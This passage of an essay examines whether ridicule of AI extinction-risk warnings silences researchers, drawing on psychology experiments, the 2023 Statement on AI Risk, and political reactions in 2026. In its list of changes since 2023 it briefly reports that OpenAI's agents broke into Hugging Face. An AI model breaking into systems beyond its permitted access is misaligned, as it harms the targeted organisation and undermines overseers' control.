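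Bender and Hanna similarly shift the burden of proof when they discuss regulation. According to Mulvihill, they want governments to make companies prove that their products are not harmful. That rule would require a company that says it is trying to build superintelligence to prove the system safe, which Tegmark wants companies to do before they build it. Maréchal rejects such an alliance because she thinks the extinction risk "is made up." On Price's principle, that claim needs a very strong argument.

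### The objection from endless imagined catastrophes

Mulloy's joke contains a serious objection. If a tiny chance of disaster were enough to stop a launch, nobody could ever launch anything. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and the bigger it is, the lower Price's bar drops. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging," after a story in which an unarmed mugger demands a wallet and threatens to kill an enormous number of people by magic. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly false, but the mugger can keep raising the number until the expected deaths outweigh the wallet.

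Price gives two answers. A practical rule has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and the probabilities that scientists give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The second answer has some force, since 89 forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at only 0.38 percent, which is still 38,000 times 1 in 10 million, and AI experts in the same exercise put it at about 3 percent. But few people can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from a chance of 1 in a million by intuition, so the gap between these estimates and 1 in 10 million may reflect how people fill in surveys more than how much they know.

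Relying on expertise is also difficult because experts disagree about AI and each side doubts the other's credentials. Bender said of Krueger and people like him, "We need to stop calling these people scientists." If ridicule discredits experts, the public can no longer use the filter that Price proposes. Critics can avoid this by asking for a mechanism that outsiders can examine, whoever offers it. The mugger offers no such mechanism, but instrumental convergence at least has a premise that opponents can attack.

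It also helps to limit how many deaths are counted. Bender mocked the number "10 to the 58," which she attributes to people who count everyone who might ever be born. She found a real weakness in that reasoning, because with so many lives at stake, a chance of 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> would mean 100 million expected deaths, and almost any fantasy would outweigh every ordinary problem. If the count includes only the eight billion people alive now, the same chance means practically no expected deaths.

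The bar should also depend on the proposed response. Suppose an inquiry uses money that could have saved 80 lives. If the inquiry would remove the danger, it is justified once the chance of killing eight billion people exceeds 1 in 100 million. A halt to AI development that caused eight million deaths, for example by delaying new medicines, would need a chance above 1 in 1,000. People are therefore obliged to listen to an argument at a much lower probability than would oblige them to stop an industry. People can also imagine disasters that precautions would cause, such as a plague that only the abandoned AI could have cured. Where nobody has evidence for either story, the two roughly cancel.

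In 2008, a few people warned that the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicist Brian Cox used a crude insult for anyone who believed it. CERN, which built the collider, published a safety report explaining that cosmic rays with energies at least as high as the collider's had been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it.

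## Effects on open discussion

CERN answered the warning about black holes with an argument, while Brian Cox insulted the people who believed it. An insult can also affect people who overhear it. For example, a physicist with a smaller worry about the collider might keep it to herself. Psychologists have tested a similar idea, though with cartoons and rope rings rather than physics or AI.

### The jeer-pressure experiments

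Janes and Olson, in *Is It You or Is It Me?* (2010), describe three experiments on "jeer pressure," their term for holding back after seeing someone else ridiculed. They expected observers to worry about becoming the next target and therefore follow other people's opinions, avoid risks and think less creatively.

In the first experiment, which they had published in 2000, each participant watched one of three eight-minute videos of a stand-up comedian. In one, the comedian mocked another man, whom a lonely hearts club had rejected because it wasn't that desperate. In the second he told the same jokes about himself. In the third the jokes had no victim. The participants then did three tasks:

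- **Conformity.** They rated how funny some cartoons were, on a sheet that already showed ratings from earlier participants. Janes and Olson had made these up and given the funniest cartoons the lowest scores, so anyone who stayed close to them was probably following the crowd.
- **Fear of failure.** They threw rope rings at a peg from any distance they liked. According to earlier research, people who are afraid of failing stand very close, where they can hardly miss, or very far away, where nobody expects them to succeed.
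- **Creativity.** They listed unusual uses for a brick.

The second experiment used a lesson on changing a bicycle tire. The instructor kept making mistakes, and either he or his assistant joked about them. In the third, a professor taught students to write haiku and made fun of himself, made fun of someone else or didn't joke. The table shows how the groups differed.

| Measure | Comedian | Bicycle tire | Haiku |
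|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Higher after ridicule of another person | Higher after ridicule of another person | Not measured |
| Fear of failure | Higher after ridicule of another person | Higher after ridicule of another person | Not measured |
| Creativity | No difference | No difference | Higher after the speaker ridiculed himself |

The second experiment also tested why this happens. Participants had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words, and those who had watched the assistant mock the instructor were faster at recognizing words such as "humiliated." This difference statistically accounted for their fear of failure but not for their conformity. Janes and Olson think the conformity may come from a simpler wish not to stand out.

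Contrary to the prediction, watching someone mock another person did not make people less creative than the control group in any of the three experiments. Janes and Olson suggest that in the first two, the effect may have worn off before the brick task, which came last. If so, a single joke at a conference would matter little, but years of such jokes might still have an effect.

### From cartoons to research

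The 2010 article reports which differences were statistically significant but not their size or the number of participants, so readers can't tell whether the videos changed behavior a lot or a little. *Humor as an abrasive or a lubricant in social situations* (Janes and Olson, 2015) discusses the same three studies, and nobody appears to have published a replication. The lack of one matters because many psychology findings don't hold up when studies are repeated. Spiegeloog's *Shall we do it Again?* (2024) describes a project that repeated 100 published studies and reproduced the original effect in only 39. The average effect was half its original size.

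Evidence for conformity in general is much stronger. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line when everyone else in the room had done so. *Scientists revisit Solomon Asch’s classic conformity experiments* (Dolan, 2023) reports a new version in which group pressure also changed the political opinions people expressed. But Asch's setup doesn't require anyone to laugh, so it supports the idea that people follow a group, but not that ridicule makes them do it more.

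The effect could be weaker or stronger among scientists. Participants had no stake in the cartoons, whereas a researcher who has spent years on a question has evidence to rely on. But Janes and Olson point out that the people in their videos could never have mocked the viewers. A doctoral student who hears a professor laugh at AI risk claims may need that professor's recommendation. The ridicule in the experiments was also about being unpopular or clumsy, not about holding an opinion, so the results are little evidence of whether mocking a view makes people avoid it.

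Participants in the experiments conformed to what they took to be the majority opinion, so which views jeer pressure discourages would depend on the group. It would quiet people who worry about AI takeover in a department where most find the idea silly, but on a safety team at an AI company it would quiet those who doubt the risk.

Ridicule can also teach good habits. In a 1981 study that Janes and Olson cite, students who received cartoons mocking people who skipped the course reading did better on a surprise quiz than students who received plain insults or a gentle reminder. Janes and Olson think ridicule may work better than insult because someone who gets angry at a joke looks like a poor sport. A researcher may therefore find it harder to object to being compared to a character in *The Terminator* than to being called incompetent.

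### Whether ridicule persuades

Ridicule might also change what people believe. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, recruited 813 Hungarian internet users and analyzed data from the 709 who finished their recordings. Participants first heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that Jews, bankers and the European Union secretly exploit Hungary, and rated how far they agreed. Each then heard one of four recordings: a rebuttal with facts and figures, a speech mocking people who believe such things, an appeal to sympathize with the accused groups, or a weather forecast. Afterward they rated the claims again.

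Belief fell by 0.13 standard deviations after the factual rebuttal and by 0.11 after the mockery, each roughly three points on an 80-point scale. The rebuttal group ended up 0.27 standard deviations lower than people who heard the weather forecast, and the mockery group 0.20 lower. The mockery group's difference from the forecast group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the results for rebuttal and mockery are too close to show that either method works better. The appeal to sympathy had no clear effect.

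The mocking speech also addressed the logical flaws in the conspiracy theory, so the experiment can't show what the jokes would have achieved alone. One joke was about people who believe that lizard men rule the world. Mentioning Skynet in reply to an AI risk claim works in a similar way, because it makes listeners want to keep their distance from anyone who believes the claim.

The study by Orosz and colleagues also does not show that ridicule moves people toward the truth, because they chose a theory they knew to be false. To find out whether mockery lowers belief in false claims more than in true ones, they would have had to mock a true claim as well. As a historical example of ridicule working, they cite the journalist Stetson Kennedy, who exposed the Ku Klux Klan's secret handshakes and passwords in the 1940s. Recruitment supposedly fell to zero within two weeks, but later research found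 that Kennedy had embellished his story.

*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), a review of 13 articles, rates the effect of ridicule as very small, but it relies on the Hungarian study alone for this and so adds no new evidence. The largest reduction in belief in the review, 1.3 standard deviations, came from telling people what was factually wrong with a conspiracy theory before they heard it. When people heard arguments for a theory first, their belief rose by 0.66. Many people hear the Terminator comparison before the argument about instrumental convergence, so it would be useful to know whether a joke heard first works like an argument heard first.

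People who already hold a belief firmly may react differently. *'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'* (Matthias, Benn and Harkin, 2025) reports interviews with four people who had left online conspiracy communities. Membership had given them a sense of identity, which made leaving hard. A key reason they gave for leaving was that the group's teaching conflicted with their own experience. The study did not test ridicule, and four interviews can't establish how common these experiences are. Still, a joke by LeCun probably has more chance of influencing a student who has never thought about AI takeover than of influencing Hinton.

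### What people in AI say

The best-known claim that AI risk is hard to talk about comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In May 2023 it published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In the introduction, the center wrote that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to help people start discussing them and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously.

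Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, and everyone knows that everyone else knows it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 why this can matter. Suppose ten researchers in a department are privately worried about AI. The first will speak up whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If jokes make the first researcher slightly more cautious, so that she too waits for one other person, nobody speaks, although all ten are as worried as before. A joint statement solves the problem because the organizers can gather signatures privately and publish them together.

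Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private, in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. He said even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers." Connor Leahy, who heads the London AI company Conjecture, said in ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the statement showed it was now common knowledge that the threats were real.

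Hendrycks and Leahy both wanted the public to take the risk seriously, and a warning sounds more impressive if it took courage to give. The center also didn't say what made the concerns difficult to voice. Ridicule is one possibility, but the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised another by asking whether the statement was a marketing ploy. An executive might keep quiet to avoid that suspicion, even without fearing ridicule.

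Pressure from employers is a third possible reason, and the evidence for it is more concrete. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements that put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they wouldn't promise not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, had refused to sign. In September 2026, Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team called for the industry to slow down and wrote that she was speaking in a personal capacity. Coxon's claim that senior staff soften their words in public could be true for any of these reasons.

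The surveys by Field, the London team and Katja Grace's group asked researchers what they think about AI, not whether they feel free to say it. Krueger's account of a dismissive culture is one researcher's testimony. It covers the years before 2023, so it can't show whether the same culture exists now.

### Warnings that spread anyway

Ridicule did not keep AI risk claims out of public discussion. The 2023 statement made headlines around the world. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By the time of that article, Coxon's post had passed 150 million views.

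The signatures on the July letter show that a large group inside the industry was willing to ask for something its employers might not like. They don't measure belief in extinction, because someone who expects only mass unemployment or cyberattacks could also want slower development. Granovetter's model helps explain why the letter could attract so many signatures, since a person who signs along with 1,400 others is much harder to single out for ridicule.

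These successes are limited evidence that ridicule doesn't suppress discussion, because the warnings that reached the newspapers are the ones ridicule didn't stop, and nobody has counted the others. If 500 researchers had considered warning the public in 2018 and jokes had put off 400 of them, readers would have seen articles by the other 100 and might have concluded that nothing was holding anyone back. Mockery could also delay a discussion without preventing it, or discourage students from choosing the subject while famous professors talk about it on television.

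Ridicule could just as well help warnings spread. Jokes publicize a claim, and people like to retell stories about a lone expert whom everyone laughed at. The public record doesn't rule this out either.

### The White House in 2023 and Congress in 2026

At a White House briefing in late March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a claim by an expert at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that without an indefinite pause in AI development, "literally everyone on earth will die." Reporters laughed, and Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, describes Jean-Pierre laughing too.

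The response in September 2026 was very different. The Next Web reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell." Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan pointed to another bill that would set up oversight of advanced models. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic's stock sale be delayed until Coxon's claims had been investigated.

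In May 2023, only weeks after reporters laughed at the briefing, President Biden and the vice president met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei to discuss regulation, and in October Biden signed an executive order on AI. This suggests that the laughter had not been holding the administration back. The reporters may also have been laughing at Doocy's delivery. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* credits him with making the room laugh through a series of increasingly alarming questions.

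Much else changed between the two moments:

- **The speakers.** Doocy was quoting someone from outside the companies. In 2026 the warnings came from people who had built the systems, and some of their colleagues agreed in public.
- **The technology.** In March 2023 GPT-4 had been out for about two weeks. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so politicians had a real incident to talk about.
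- **The politics.** Congressional elections were two months away, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.
- **The audience.** A post that more than 100 million people have seen is difficult for a politician to ignore, whether or not it is correct.

Dismissal continued in 2026. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, called the fears a "doom loop" and thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and talks with the government could reduce the harm. His department was then moving its classified work away from Anthropic after a dispute over military use of the company's models, so he had other reasons to play down a warning connected with it. Sacks took the warning seriously, but his demand would also have hurt Anthropic. Neither man's reaction is a reliable measure of how respectable the subject had become.

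### Pressure on skeptics

People who doubt AI risk claims face pressure as well. In *Prospect*, Ball quotes Emily Bender's complaint about whom the news media treat as experts. She says the media too readily believe people in the industry, whether they promise paradise or predict doom, while ignoring critics or putting them in the "sceptics box." When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10 percent was "not unreasonable," the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

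Bender is describing neglect, which is different from ridicule but could harm a discussion as much. A journalist who calls someone for the skeptical quote has already chosen to build the story around the other side. The Next Web's article fits her description, since it cites eight AI researchers who urged caution and only one, Gary Marcus, who saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. That is partly because it covers a wave of warnings, and an article about the laughter at the BBC's inquiry would have a different balance. Bender and Hanna also have a publisher, a podcast and regular interviews, so the news media don't ignore them completely.

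Bender, Gebru and their co-authors made the phrase "stochastic parrot" famous in 2021 as a description of language models that string words together without understanding them. Altman mocked the phrase in December 2022, posting, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." He signed the extinction statement less than six months later. His joke implies that people may also learn to speak by picking up patterns, but he gave no reason in the post to think this is all that people do.

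LeCun has been an even more frequent target. In a 2022 podcast he said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000," would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, people were posting correct chatbot answers to such questions. The posts were often gleeful, but they also contained evidence against a specific prediction. Without the jokes, more of an argument would remain in them than in many of LeCun's own remarks about doomers, although getting one question right doesn't show that a model understands the physical world.

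Russell plainly ridiculed LeCun when he remarked that people had explained instrumental convergence to him "in very simple terms." Explaining every doubt as denial or wishful thinking is also ridicule. A young researcher who thinks the risk is small and wants a job on a company's safety team may find this as discouraging as a worried student finds jokes about Skynet. The most serious penalty on record in this debate required no ridicule, and it fell on a critic of the companies. Google forced Gebru out in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper that made "stochastic parrot" famous, though the company said that she had resigned.

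### What a study would have to measure

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI researchers keep quiet about their views on AI risk, whether jokes are the reason, or how long the effect of a joke lasts. Fairly ordinary methods could help answer these questions.

One method is a list experiment, which lets people admit something embarrassing without revealing their individual answers. Half of the researchers would see four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper in the past month," and say only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, "I have kept quiet about AI risk because colleagues might laugh at me." If the first group reports an average of 1.8 and the second an average of 2.1, the estimate is that about 30 percent of researchers have kept quiet for this reason. Even with 1,000 people in each group, that estimate could easily be off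 by nine percentage points. A separate group should get a version about hiding doubts about AI risk because colleagues might laugh.

The second is an experiment like Janes and Olson's with researchers as participants. Each would watch a recording of a seminar in which an audience member asks a question about AI takeover. The speaker would give a serious answer, make a joke, or make the same joke and add a reason. The questioner would be worried about takeover in half of the recordings and think the worry is exaggerated in the other half. Afterward the researchers could submit their own question to a real public panel on AI, some under their names and others anonymously.

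Comparing named and anonymous questions would help to show whether the joke silenced people or persuaded them. If it reduced only the named questions, it would have changed what people are willing to say, but if it reduced both, it would probably have changed how seriously they take the subject. If the reduction disappeared when the speaker added a reason, that would suggest that a joke doesn't discourage questions when it comes with an argument. Inviting questions again a month later would show whether any effect lasted, since Janes and Olson suspected that some effects fade within minutes.

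With 1,200 researchers, or 400 for each kind of answer, the study could reliably detect a drop from 40 to 30 percent in the share who submit a question. At the response rate Field got, recruiting them would require inviting about 12,000 people. The invitation should describe a study of seminars and not mention AI takeover, because researchers who find that subject silly would otherwise be the most likely to delete the invitation.
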